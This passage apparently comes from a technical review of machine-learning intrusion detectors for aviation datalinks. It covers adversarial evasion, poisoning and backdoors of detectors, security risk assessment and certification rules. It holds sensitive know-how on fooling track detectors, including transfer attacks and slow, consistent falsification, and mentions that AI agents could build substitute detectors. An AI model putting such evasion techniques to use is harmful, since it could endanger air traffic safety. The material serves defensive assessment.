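An attacker needs the detector's weights to calculate the gradient exactly. Researchers call an attack that uses them a white-box attack. It is a sensible worst case, since an insider could copy the weights or an intruder could steal them from a supplier.

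With query access, the attacker can submit inputs and see the detector's outputs but doesn't have its weights. Some methods need the detector's confidence score, while others need only its verdict. Both are difficult to use on a datalink because a navigation provider has no reason to show outsiders what its detector flagged, and each attempt is a radio transmission that may set off an alarm. An IDPS could reveal more than an IDS because outsiders may notice the effects of blocking.

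In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute detector, finds changes to the false messages that fool it, and relies on the same changes fooling the real one. The attacker needs no contact with the real detector beforehand. This is probably the most realistic option for an outsider who targets ADS-B, because detector designs are published and much of the training data is open to researchers.

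### Tests on ADS-B detectors

Shang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Deep-Learning-Based ADS-B Spoofing Detection*, attacked a supervised classifier. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), from the same group, report in *Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models* that the altered examples fooled it. They call the choice of a supervised target the biggest flaw of the earlier work, since labelled attacks are scarce in practice. That criticism is weaker now that Ngamboé and colleagues have also trained on labelled attacks.

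Luo and colleagues studied four unsupervised detectors. Two of them, an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM), predict the next message. The other two, an LSTM encoder-decoder and a variational autoencoder (VAE), reconstruct the messages they receive.

The researchers trained the detectors on 50 flights from OpenSky and tested them on 40 others, with one message every 10 seconds. Half of the test data was genuine. The other half contained simulated attacks, namely random position errors, slow drifts in speed or altitude, and a track that disappeared. They then altered the test data with FGSM, with a version that takes repeated small steps, and with a new method of their own, using full knowledge of each detector. With changes of up to 0.05, the new method had these effects:

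| Detector | Genuine data flagged, before | Genuine data flagged, after | False data missed, before | False data missed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9.1% | 94.5% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| GRU | 9.0% | 92.8% | 10.9% | 2.8% |
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 7.9% | 91.0% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| VAE | 4.9% | 91.1% | 7.7% | 2.4% |

The older methods were weaker. FGSM raised the share of genuine data that the VAE flagged to 25.8%, and repeated steps raised it to 60.6%.

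The detectors' accuracy fell from 90–94% to 51–53%, but only because they flagged nearly everything. They missed less false data than before, and Luo and colleagues suggest that the alterations made it look even more abnormal. Luo and colleagues present the drop in accuracy as a successful attack. They list hiding false data as one of an attacker's two possible goals, but none of their average results shows an attack achieving this.

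Calling these "false alarms" is debatable, because the researchers had altered every genuine message that the detectors flagged, and an alarm about an altered message is arguably correct. The paper also does not compare its changes with random ones of the same size. That comparison matters because random noise, which requires no gradient, set off Habler and Shabtai's detector at the first false message.

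An attacker can still benefit from causing alarms, especially against an IDPS, but would have to replace the broadcasts of many real aircraft at once, which is much harder than adding one false track.

### Transfer between the four detectors

Luo and colleagues also tested the other three detectors on data altered to fool the LSTM, this time with changes of up to 0.07. Their new method reduced the GRU's accuracy by 36.9%, the encoder-decoder's by 35.4% and the VAE's by 28.5%. FGSM reduced accuracy by between 14.2% and 18.6%.

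An attacker therefore doesn't need the exact model, at least to cause alarms. The paper also infers that all other existing ADS-B detectors are vulnerable, but the test can't support so broad a claim. The four detectors have similar designs, since the encoder-decoder and the VAE also contain LSTM or GRU layers. The VAE, which differs most from the LSTM in design, lost the least accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested transformers or graph networks. They also describe no substitute trained on different flights from the real detector, though an outsider would probably have to train one that way.

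### How much adversarial training recovered

Adversarial training adds altered examples to the training data so that the detector learns to handle them. Luo and colleagues added 20 of the 40 attacked flights to the training set and used the other 20 for testing:

| Detector | Accuracy before the attack | Under the new attack | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 90.1% | 51.4% | 75.4% |
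| GRU | 90.0% | 52.0% | 77.9% |
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 91.8% | 52.7% | 78.2% |
| VAE | 93.7% | 51.6% | 77.3% |

Retraining recovered 61% to 68% of the lost accuracy, but the detectors still misclassified at least a fifth of the data. Against FGSM, accuracy returned to between 84% and 89%.

These figures may overstate how well the defence works. The test used the same attack with the same settings as the training, and the researchers did not calculate a new attack against the retrained detectors. They accept that attackers can keep changing their methods and that adversarial training can't solve this.

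Retraining may also have poisoned the detectors by accident. The attacked flights contained simulated false data as well as altered genuine data, so retraining on whole flights would also have taught the detectors to accept some false tracks. The paper gives only overall accuracy after retraining, so the recovered accuracy could hide an increase in missed attacks.

### What a disguised message has to do on a real link

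Deceiving a control centre is harder than changing numbers in a file, because the altered values must first fit into a message that receivers can decode. ADS-B usually reports altitude in steps of 25 feet, for example, so a change of 3 feet may be lost when the transmitter rounds the value.

The messages must also describe a flight that an aircraft could make, and they must still mislead the controller. If an attacker wants an aircraft to appear 1,000 feet too high, but the only version that the detector accepts is 50 feet too high, the attack has in effect failed. The false track must also match the data from any other sensors covering the area.

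The tests by Luo and colleagues imposed none of these conditions. They limited only the size of the change, and did not convert that limit into feet or knots. If the scale from 0 to 1 covered altitudes from the ground to 40,000 feet, a change of 0.05 would be 2,000 feet, or twice the usual vertical separation. Luo and colleagues call their changes "imperceptible", a term from research on images, where a person can't see a slight change in a pixel, but a controller could easily see a change of 2,000 feet.

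Research on ordinary computer networks has the same problem. Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, argues that evasion is a concrete threat only if an attacker can carry it out on a real network, and proposes four criteria for valid examples. They carry over to ADS-B quite naturally (the examples here are new):

| Criterion | An altered message that would fail it |
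|---|---|
| Values stay within their range | A ground speed below zero |
| Yes-or-no fields stay yes or no | A value of 0.04 for whether the aircraft is on the ground |
| Each item belongs to one category | An aircraft that is partly a helicopter and partly an airliner |
| Related fields agree | A reported speed of 450 knots, but only 1 km covered in 10 seconds |

Nassiri (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. The study alters features of network traffic without checking that the protocol would allow the result, so it treats its evasion results as a weakness of the model rather than proof that an attacker could send such traffic. The ADS-B results should be read the same way.

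Evasion can still be practical. Cretin and colleagues got past a track detector with a consistent 100 km shift, which met the second and third conditions and used no gradient. For now, slow and consistent falsification seems a more practical way past a track detector than the mathematical attacks, although an attacker could try to combine the two.

### Transfer between network intrusion detectors

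Recent studies of network intrusion detectors have tested attack transfer on more kinds of model. These detectors classify connections between computers, so their error rates are of little use for predicting error rates on ADS-B or CPDLC, but the patterns may be similar.

The broadest of these studies, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026), altered malicious traffic in eight ways to fool one substitute neural network, then tested the altered traffic on fifteen detectors. The three most effective methods, including FGSM, had median success rates of 82% to 88%. Others were much weaker, so a detector that resists one attack may fail against another.

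Averaged over all the attacks and detectors, 56% of the altered traffic passed as normal according to the body of the paper, but 41% according to the abstract. The 56% figure appears to be correct. Average recall fell from 87% on unaltered attacks to 67% on a test set in which 47% of the attacks were altered, and a success rate of about 56% would produce that drop.

Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, required the altered traffic to meet some basic conditions. Values had to stay within the range of the training data, for instance, and impossible combinations of protocol flags were not allowed. Their substitute was a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network. With repeated gradient steps and changes of up to 0.03, they measured:

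| Detector | Accuracy on unaltered traffic | Accuracy on altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 98.2% | 35.0% |
| Logistic regression | 96.1% | 75.4% |
| Convolutional network | 94.1% | 80.5% |
| Random forest | 99.9% | 80.5% |

As expected, the detector of the same type as the substitute did worst by far. The paper's conclusion that the random forest is robust is doubtful. The forest's accuracy was exactly 80.49% against both FGSM and the repeated steps, at all three sizes of change. About 80% of the traffic in the dataset is benign, so a detector that labelled everything benign would score about the same, and the forest may have been missing every attack.

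Attacks that queried the detector were mostly weaker. One that used only the detector's verdicts reduced the perceptron's accuracy from 97.9% to 92.1%, but the forest's fell further, from 99.7% to 81.7%. The researchers limited the number of queries, so an attacker who made more might do better.

Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi report that attacks hardly transferred to a second dataset, where the perceptron lost less than 4 points. This is weak evidence that operators are safer when their traffic differs from the attacker's, because the detectors had little accuracy to lose on that dataset. Benign traffic made up 72.6% of it, so a detector that never raises an alarm would score 72.6%. All four detectors scored below that before they were attacked.

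### Retraining and combining detectors

Alatawi compared adversarial training with ensembles, in which several models decide together:

| Defence | Average share of altered attacks that passed as normal | An attack that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | FGSM, above 80% on a typical detector |
| Ensemble | 52% to 60% | Repeated gradient steps, 98% |
| Adversarial training | 25% | Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), 44% |
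| Both | 3% | ZOO, 27% |

Zeroth-order optimisation estimates the gradient by querying a model many times, in this case the substitute. Adversarial training cut the success rate of FGSM to 3%, but zeroth-order optimisation remained fairly effective.

The ensembles' poor result doesn't settle whether combining different kinds of models helps, because seven of the nine members were based on decision trees and an eighth was the network that the attacks were designed to fool. For aircraft tracks, a better combination might pair an autoencoder with a fingerprint check on the radio signal, since changing the reported positions would not affect that check. But two detectors that receive the same five values per message may miss the same attack even if their designs differ, as three neural detectors did when Chevrot and colleagues shifted a flight by a constant 132 km.

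The 3% in the last row is impressive, but the training included all eight attacks used in the test. Alatawi also trained a classifier to identify which attack had produced each altered example, and it was right 97% of the time, so the attacks evidently leave recognisable traces. A defence that had learned those traces would score well on this test but might fail against an attack that left different ones.

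*Adversarial attack and defense in AI-powered intrusion detection* reports a similarly large recovery. FGSM reduced one detector's accuracy from 99.7% to 1.14%, but a version with adversarial training and feature squeezing reached 98.73% under attack. Feature squeezing makes the inputs coarser so that small changes disappear.

Alatawi's study did not include an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and designs the attack against it. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that use rows of numbers, finds that researchers have rarely tested defences against such attackers. High scores after retraining are therefore best treated as an upper limit on the protection it provides.

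Adversarial training and feature squeezing pose a further difficulty in aviation because both make a detector less sensitive to small changes, and gradual attacks begin with small changes. A detector trained to ignore a disturbance of 100 feet would also miss the first step of an 82-foot drift. Researchers who test these defences on aircraft tracks should therefore report whether the detector became slower to detect ordinary gradual attacks.

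### Checks that limit the attacker's choices

Physical consistency checks, such as comparing the vertical rate with the change in altitude, rule out many of the changes a gradient attack could otherwise make. Apart from measurement errors, the five values that Chevrot and colleagues use for each message all follow from the aircraft's successive positions and altitudes. An attacker who has to keep them consistent across the 30 messages can't change all 150 values independently, and can choose at most three coordinates per message. Limits on how fast an airliner can turn or climb reduce the choices further.

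The review describes a related defence that adds constraints which genuine data satisfy automatically. Altered data are likely to violate them unless the attacker has allowed for them. Attackers can take the laws of motion into account, so consistency rules based on those laws should stop careless attacks and make careful ones harder, but they can't expose a false track that obeys the rules.

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) combines the autoencoder's error with checks for signs of deliberate alteration. On traffic from household and other connected devices, its two detectors scored at least 0.99 on every measure, including recall and precision. However, these scores are for detecting one family of attacks, and aircraft tracks vary in ways that such traffic does not.

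Independent surveillance, such as radar or cross-checks between receivers, is the strongest defence because it doesn't depend on how well a false track imitates normal flight.

Senn, Tresoldi and colleagues (2025) deceived two commercial multilateration systems in *Universal Spoofing of Real-World Aircraft Multilateration*. The attack known from laboratory work had failed, and deceiving these systems took considerably more effort than deceiving ADS-B. Multilateration therefore makes a false track much harder to create, but not impossible. Primary radar detects reflections from the aircraft itself, so it doesn't rely on the aircraft's transmissions, but it is expensive and has a limited range.

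## Assessing the security risk of a learned detector

A detector that attackers can poison or evade may still be worth installing. The operator has to weigh the harm it would prevent against the harm it could cause if attacked. Aviation has an established procedure for this, the security risk assessment.

### How an assessment works

Assessors first decide which services to examine. The *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Guide* (2023) from CANSO, the trade association of air navigation providers, advises them to identify the suppliers and outside organisations those services depend on.

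Assessors then list the assets. A primary asset is a service or piece of information that the operation needs, such as CPDLC or a radar track. A supporting asset is something the service relies on, such as a server, a cable, a program or a technician. Attackers harm primary assets through supporting ones, so each threat scenario traces an attack from its entry point, through the supporting assets, to its effect on air traffic. Assessors can often take that effect from an existing safety assessment, because a lost clearance may have the same consequences whether a fault or an attacker caused it.

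Next comes the rating. ICAO's *Global Cyber Risk Considerations* (2025) multiplies three scores:

residual risk = likelihood × impact × vulnerability

Likelihood and impact are scored from 1 to 5. Vulnerability is scored from 0.2, when effective protection is widely used, to 1, when there is none, so the highest possible risk is 25. If the result is too high, the assessors choose controls, check that the controls don't cause harm themselves, and score the scenario again. Senior managers must accept any remaining risk.

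ICAO illustrates the method with an invented attack on CPDLC, in which an intruder in the ground network replaces a clearance to climb to flight level 260 with one to descend to 190. The experts in the example give this a likelihood of 2, because there are no recent cases, and an impact of 3, or "major". The messages carry a cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from the content to detect accidental errors, but an intruder who changes the content can recalculate the number. The experts therefore set the vulnerability at 0.8, and the risk is 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. This is "low" on ICAO's scale, but they round it up to 5, call it "medium-low" and look for more controls.

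The impact score seems too low because it comes from an earlier safety assessment in which software faults caused the false clearances. A fault would produce a wrong level more or less by chance, whereas an attacker can choose a level that another aircraft occupies. If the worst credible result is a collision, the impact is 5 and the risk is 8.

That earlier assessment also set a target of no more than one undetected false clearance per 100,000 flight hours. ICAO notes that adding the attack may change the expected rate, but gives no new figure. The experts probably could not calculate one, because a likelihood score of 2 is not a frequency.

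### The standards for aircraft and ground systems

The main standard for a detector on the ground is ED-205A, *Process Standard for Security Certification and Declaration of ATM ANS Ground Systems* (2022), from EUROCAE, which writes Europe's standards for aviation equipment. ED-205A gives a process for judging whether a ground system is secure enough to use, and covers effects on operations and commercial interests as well as safety.

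An onboard detector, such as the filter that the vACCINE project abandoned, would have to go through aircraft certification. Security has been a mandatory part of certification in Europe since 2020, according to Blecken, Hintze and God (2024). ED-202B, EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), sets out the security process and improves on the 2014 edition's guidance on analysing the impact of changes. Its companion, ED-203A, *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (announced in EUROCAE, 2018), explains how to carry it out. The US standards body RTCA publishes the same two documents as DO-326B and DO-356A.

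The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not automatically recognise the newest edition. Its *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) accepts the 2014 edition, ED-202A, as one way to comply. In July 2026, *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026) still listed ED-202A as the recognised edition, although the new guidance it announced explains how to apply ED-202B. An applicant who wants to use ED-202B should therefore settle this with EASA early.

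SAE International's *Commercial Aircraft Information Security, Part 2, Risk Assessment Methodology* (2026) is a separate standard for airlines' own ground systems that connect to aircraft. Research projects under the SESAR partnership use a method called SecRAM. SINTEF's *Integrating cyber security in the European ATM research and development projects* describes much the same steps as ICAO's method, ending in a set of security requirements for the new system.

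### What Part-IS requires

The European Union's Part-IS rules make a security risk assessment compulsory, and standards describe how to do one. Airport operators and aircraft manufacturers have had to comply with the rules since 16 October 2025, according to *EU regulation on information security Part-IS*, a page from the Swiss aviation authority, FOCA. Airlines and air navigation providers have had to comply since 22 February 2026 (Papageorgiou, 2026, *Part-IS is now fully applicable*). Some small operators are exempt, such as those that fly only light aircraft.

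The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023) requires airlines and navigation providers to run a management system for information security. Each organisation must identify everything it operates or receives that could be exposed to attack, including its connections with other organisations, and assign a level to each risk to aviation safety. It must then treat the unacceptable risks, detect and respond to incidents, and recover to a safe state within a time it has set beforehand.

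Several provisions bear directly on a learned detector:

- Detection measures must identify "deviations from predetermined functional performance baselines" and trigger warnings. This resembles a description of an anomaly detector, but the rule names no technology, so simpler monitoring could also satisfy it. It does not require automatic blocking.
- Controls must not introduce new unacceptable risks to aviation safety. A provider therefore has to assess the detector as a possible source of risk as well as a defence.
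- If a contractor manages part of the organisation's information security, the organisation remains responsible for overseeing it and must make sure that the authority can inspect it.
- Organisations must tell each other about risks they share. In federated learning, this could include a participant whose training system an intruder has entered.

A company that supplies communication services to a control centre may not know how a lost message would affect traffic. Under the regulation, such suppliers therefore analyse the effect on their own service and pass the result to the air traffic service provider, which evaluates the effect on safety.

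### A CPDLC detector that can block messages

Suppose a navigation provider installs a learned detector between the computer that sends its controllers' CPDLC messages and the network that carries them to the radio stations. The detector reads messages in both directions, compares them with flight plans and radar tracks, and deletes any that it judges to be forged. (This system and its ratings are invented.)

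The assessment boundary has to include the detector's server, the training recordings, the supplier who retrains the detector, and the flight plans and tracks it receives, because the detector's verdicts depend on them all. The radio link and the aircraft are outside the boundary because the detector has no control over them.

The primary assets are the controllers' clearances and the crews' replies, which have to arrive on time and unaltered. Confidentiality matters less, since CPDLC on VHF is unencrypted anyway. The supporting assets include the existing computers and cables, but the table lists only what the detector adds:

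| Added by the detector | Attack scenario | Effect on air traffic | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An insider adds forged clearances to the recordings and labels them genuine | The detector later passes similar forgeries | Compare recordings with the centre's log of sent messages; test on fixed reference data |
| Update channel | An intruder at the supplier distributes an altered model | Every centre that installs it has the same weakness | Signed updates; tests before installation; one centre at a time |
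| Model file | An intruder copies the weights | The attacker can design forgeries in private until the detector accepts one | Encrypt the file; restrict and record access |
| Flight plan and radar feeds | An intruder alters a flight plan | A genuine clearance looks wrong, or a forged one looks right | Authenticate the feeds; never block on this evidence alone |
| Alarm console | An intruder hides alarms or creates thousands of false ones | Staff miss an attack or stop trusting the alarms | Personal accounts; a second copy of every alarm on another system |
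| Power to block | An intruder, or somebody who provokes false alarms, gets genuine clearances deleted | Crews miss instructions and controllers have to use voice | A cap on the number of blocks; immediate notice to the controller; an off switch |

A digital signature on an update proves that the supplier issued it, but an intruder inside the supplier's training system can poison the model before the supplier signs it. The provider therefore needs its own tests, though a model with a backdoor may pass those as well.

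The detector's position in the network also limits its benefit. ICAO's intruder could be in the provider's servers, in the communication company's network or at a radio station. If the intruder changes the clearance at the radio station, a detector at the control centre will have examined only the genuine version. Catching the change would require a second detector further along, or a receiver that compares the transmitted message with the centre's log.

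### How small failures combine

Scoring each scenario separately can hide a serious attack made up of minor steps. In *Towards cybersecurity risk assessment for future ATM*, Stelkens-Kobsch, Morlang and colleagues point out that threats that are low-risk individually can become much more serious when an expert attacker combines them. Their paper comes from SEC-AIRSPACE, a project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026 and cost about €1 million, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SEC-AIRSPACE*.

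The project set out to improve SecRAM, which gives analysts "catalogues", or spreadsheets of typical assets, threats and vulnerabilities. An earlier study, *An evaluation of practitioners’ perceptions of a security risk assessment methodology*, had found that most practitioners liked SecRAM but were less satisfied with the process of applying it. Stelkens-Kobsch and colleagues report that many projects had trouble identifying relevant assets with the catalogues, which concentrate on technical equipment and are rarely updated. This is a particular problem for machine learning, because an analyst working from an old list of servers and routers may never think of training data as something to protect.

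The researchers merged several existing lists into one classification of assets and used it to diagram how assets depend on each other. In their example, an attack on an aircraft's network router affects the exchange of planned trajectories, then the flight information that depends on it, and possibly the safety of the flight. The diagram also includes the person who maintains the equipment, who is missing from the ordinary system drawing.

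A diagram of the blocking detector could show a similar chain. An attacker steals the password of a maintenance technician, who can't send clearances but can install models. The attacker installs a model that flags genuine clearances, and automatic blocking deletes them. If the same account can edit the alarm console, the attacker can also hide the alarms. Separate accounts for the model and the console would break the chain, but an analyst who scored the password, the model and the console on separate rows might not notice the need for them.

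According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, by August 2024 the project had a method for analysing such chains, and a SESAR project on future datalink infrastructure had used the project's lists of threats and vulnerabilities. *Air Traffic Management Security in the Digital Age* (2025) also reports a web-based tool and describes validation as still under way. Evidence for the improvement is limited so far. The first test of the classification was internal and covered two use cases, one on future datalinks, and the researchers warn that the classification may have gaps.

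### Advisory use compared with blocking

An advisory detector can work on a copy of the traffic, sent over a connection that carries data in one direction only. It then has no means of deleting or delaying a message. The table scores three attacks on ICAO's scale, with a likelihood of 2 and a vulnerability of 0.8 before controls:

| Attack | Advisory | Blocking | Blocking with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
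| A poisoned detector misses a forged clearance | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| An altered detector flags every message | 3.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| An intruder deletes clearances without the controller knowing | Not possible | 6.4 | 3.2 |

The first attack has an impact of 3 in both designs, but only if the centre has kept its other checks, because the forgery then reaches the crew as it would have without a detector. In the second attack, an advisory detector creates extra work (impact 2), while a blocking one cuts off the text link (impact 3). The third attack has an impact of 4 because the controller may be relying on a clearance that never arrived. The controls in the last column reduce the vulnerability to 0.4, except in the first row, where it falls only to 0.6 because tests can miss a backdoor.

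The provider has to weigh these scores against the detector's benefit. Suppose the detector reduces the vulnerability to ICAO's tampering attack from 0.8 to 0.6, which lowers that risk from 4.8 to 3.6. Without controls, a blocking detector would also create a new risk of 6.4, which is larger than the original tampering risk. With controls, the new risk is 3.2 and blocking becomes defensible. Differences of about a point mean little, because the scores only rank scenarios, and a likelihood score of 4 doesn't mean an event is twice as likely as one scored 2. Still, the comparison shows that the case for blocking depends on the cap, the notice to the controller and the separate accounts, as well as on the detector's accuracy.

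ICAO's example suggests how safety engineers would react to a learned detector. Security experts first proposed new equipment to protect the CPDLC system, but safety experts rejected it because it would create new points of failure and force a review of the whole safety assessment and of other systems. Both groups then agreed on tighter access rights, stricter background checks and better physical security. A detector that blocks messages would meet the same objection, but an advisory detector that reads a copy of the data stream mostly avoids it.

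Advisory use therefore seems the better starting point. The provider could record which messages the detector would have blocked and check them against the centre's log. After some months, it could use the measured rate of wrongful blocks in a second assessment.

### Rating an attacker who has left no record

Likelihood is the least reliable of the three scores. Engineers can estimate how often a component fails by counting past failures, but CANSO describes attacks on air traffic management as limited so far, and a successful forgery may leave no trace. CANSO advises providers to explain to those involved that the likelihood of an attack does not depend on past incidents in aviation. It adds that assessors mostly assume a serious attacker can succeed against a chosen target whatever the defences.

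ICAO also defines likelihood by capability and intent, but its scale still gives weight to past examples. A score of 2 means there are no recent cases, some evidence of intent, and a method apparently not developed enough to succeed. Assessors who use this scale may rate datalink attacks as unlikely partly because few organisations have been looking for them.

STAC, the technical service of the French civil aviation authority, presents a method that compares attackers' capability and intent with the minimum capability needed to attack the target. In 2026, Ziazi and colleagues sent fake flight instructions to real avionics from a software ground station, so the technique for this radio attack is now well developed. ICAO's example leaves out the radio route, so its score of 2 should not be reused for radio attacks.

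In 2026, general-purpose AI agents proved capable of breaking into computer systems. On the ground side, ICAO's experts had judged that an outside attack on the provider's network would be fairly difficult to prepare and carry out, so they aimed their extra controls at insiders. That judgement is weaker if an agent can do the skilled work for someone with a motive but little expertise. Such an agent could perhaps also train a substitute for the detector and test forgeries against it, which would otherwise require knowledge of both aviation and machine learning.

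Skill is only one part of an attack. An AI agent doesn't give anyone a motive, a pass to the server room or a transmitter within range of an aircraft, and defenders can use agents to find weaknesses first. It would be reasonable to raise the likelihood most for systems that outsiders can reach over the internet, such as a supplier's update service, and less for an isolated server. The effect on ICAO's example, with the vulnerability kept at 0.8, would be:

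| Likelihood | Risk with an impact of 3 | Risk with an impact of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 (low) | 8 (medium-low) |
| 3 | 7.2 (medium-low) | 12 (medium) |
| 4 | 9.6 (medium-low) | 16 (medium-high) |

The same attack can thus be rated anywhere from "low" to "medium-high", depending on two judgements on which informed people could disagree. More complex mathematics would not remove this uncertainty. Engage's *Collaborative cyber security management framework* describes a project to adapt SecRAM for Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probabilities of linked events combine. These could suit chains of small failures, but someone would still have to estimate the probability that an attacker tries.

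A provider can instead check whether its decision would change if the likelihood were higher. At a likelihood of 4, the silent deletion of clearances scores 6.4 even with the controls in place. If that score is above the provider's limit, the provider should choose protection that works regardless of the attacker's skill, such as a one-way connection, or a cap on blocking that runs on separate hardware and that no account on the detector can change.

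### Keeping the assessment up to date

Part-IS requires a new assessment when an exposed element or a connection with another organisation changes, when the knowledge behind the ratings changes, or when the organisation learns something from an incident. Retraining replaces the detector's decision rule, so it seems prudent to treat each new model as a change that requires a new assessment. Evidence about what AI agents can do would count as new knowledge.

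Frequent updates conflict with the way aviation approves software. CANSO explains that safety-critical systems often need a long reliability test before a new release goes into service, which makes it hard to fix security flaws quickly. For a learned detector, this can delay updates to the model as well as the software. While a new model is being tested, the old one stays in service with any weakness the update was meant to remove. In the meantime, the provider could switch the detector from blocking to advisory use, if it has assessed that mode beforehand.

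Incidents also need a procedure. EUROCAE's ED-206, *Guidance on Security Event Management* (June 2022, published by RTCA as DO-392), covers security events that endanger an aircraft or could do so if uncorrected. EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-72 SG-3*, gives 31 March 2027 as the target date for a revision.

If a provider discovers a backdoor in its model that could significantly endanger flights, Part-IS requires it to notify its authority and the organisation that designed the system as soon as it knows. A full report must normally follow within 72 hours. The provider must also keep records of events that may need to be reassessed to reveal a missed incident. For a detector, those records should include the messages it passed as well as those it flagged, because a poisoned model's mistakes will be among the messages it passed.

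## Approving machine learning for aviation safety services

A security risk assessment covers what an attacker could do to a detector. An authority that approves equipment for a safety service also needs evidence that the software works as intended. Aviation engineers have produced such evidence for ordinary software for decades, but their method assumes that people wrote the program line by line.

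### Why tracing requirements to code doesn't work

The main software standards are DO-178C for aircraft and DO-278A for ground systems. Under both, engineers write down what the system must do, divide this into smaller requirements, and link each one to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. If a CPDLC system must reject clearances more than two minutes old, for example, a reviewer can find the line of code that compares the times and the tests with clearances just under and just over the limit.

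An autoencoder has no line of code that implements the requirement "flag a false descent". That behaviour comes from thousands of weights that training adjusted together, and nobody can trace the requirement to any one of them. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a further problem with measuring test coverage. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have run, and treat the rest as a gap. In a neural network, every neuron takes part in every calculation to some extent, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing. Models are also usually trained on different computers from the equipment that will run them, which can change their behaviour slightly.

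### What learning assurance asks for

Learning assurance, a term from EASA, is the evidence that developers found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and works on new data. The evidence covers the conditions of use, the data, the training and the model's performance in service.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats defining the operating domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, as central. For a track detector, the domain might specify the region, aircraft types, receiver spacing and level of satellite-navigation interference. Writing down these conditions exposes weaknesses early. For example, the autoencoder of Chevrot and colleagues handles mid-route descents poorly, so its domain statement would have to exclude them or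 give a separate error rate for them.

The training data must then represent that domain. Developers set requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and keep records that connect each version of the model to the recordings used to train it. These records also help an operator undo poisoning.

Next, the developers choose performance measures and test the model on independent data. EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new data than in testing. After training, engineers freeze the model, install it on its real hardware and verify it again. Once the model is in service, the operator monitors its performance and investigates any decline.

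All this suits a model that forecasts lost connections better than one that detects attackers. A statistical limit on errors assumes that the test data and future data come from the same distribution. A large sample of ordinary flights represents next year's ordinary flights fairly well, but attackers can break the assumption by deliberately choosing cases the sample left out.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review which found that formal verification, monitoring during operation and restrictions on system design each satisfy only some certification objectives. The paper also reports that developers have made learned systems fit conventional assurance up to Development Assurance Level (DAL) C in a few cases, such as a runway sign classifier. The levels run from A, where a software failure could be catastrophic, through C, where it could have major effects, to E, where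 it would have no effect on safety.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

EASA's concept paper gives the most detailed guidance on attacks. It isn't binding, but EASA can apply its objectives to individual projects. In Issue 02, published in March 2024, EASA asks applicants to identify the security risks that machine learning introduces, document their protections, and verify that the protections work. The risks it lists include poisoning, evasion and "oracle" attacks. In an oracle attack, the attacker submits chosen inputs and studies the outputs. EASA concedes that no protection has proved effective in all cases and that a learned system may lose its protection faster than ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants these systems to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks.

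EASA suggests STRIP as an example of a check for poisoning before a model enters service. STRIP blends an input with several others and checks whether the model's output stays suspiciously constant, as it may when a backdoor trigger controls the output. Its inventors designed it to screen inputs, so it can expose a backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger. They also first developed it for images. Blending two aircraft tracks could produce a flight that no aircraft could make, so someone would need to show that STRIP works on tracks.

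EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which act with little or no human involvement. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems act automatically while a person oversees them. A detector that only raises alarms would fit Level 1, and one that blocks messages would be at least Level 2.

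The proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, is meant to turn this guidance into rules. EASA published it on 10 November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. EASA's responses were still pending in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and a second proposal was to adapt the general framework to each part of aviation. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, includes amending the regulations on air traffic management, ground equipment and Part-IS. A ground detector should therefore come under the new rules eventually.

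The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and affects aviation mainly through these rules. EASA (2026) explains that Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law and the two laws have to work together. NPA 2025-07 responds to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. One of these, Article 15, requires systems to resist attempts to manipulate them and names poisoning and adversarial examples. CEN's *prEN 18282*, a general cybersecurity standard to support the Act, went out for comment in May 2026.

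A datalink detector may not count as high-risk. A recital in the Act as adopted says that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure. The supplier of an advisory detector might make a similar argument in aviation. The argument would be weaker for a detector that can delete a clearance, because its malfunction could endanger a flight directly.

The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 should supply the detailed engineering method. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), regulators should recognise it as a way to comply with EASA's future rules. The committee had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

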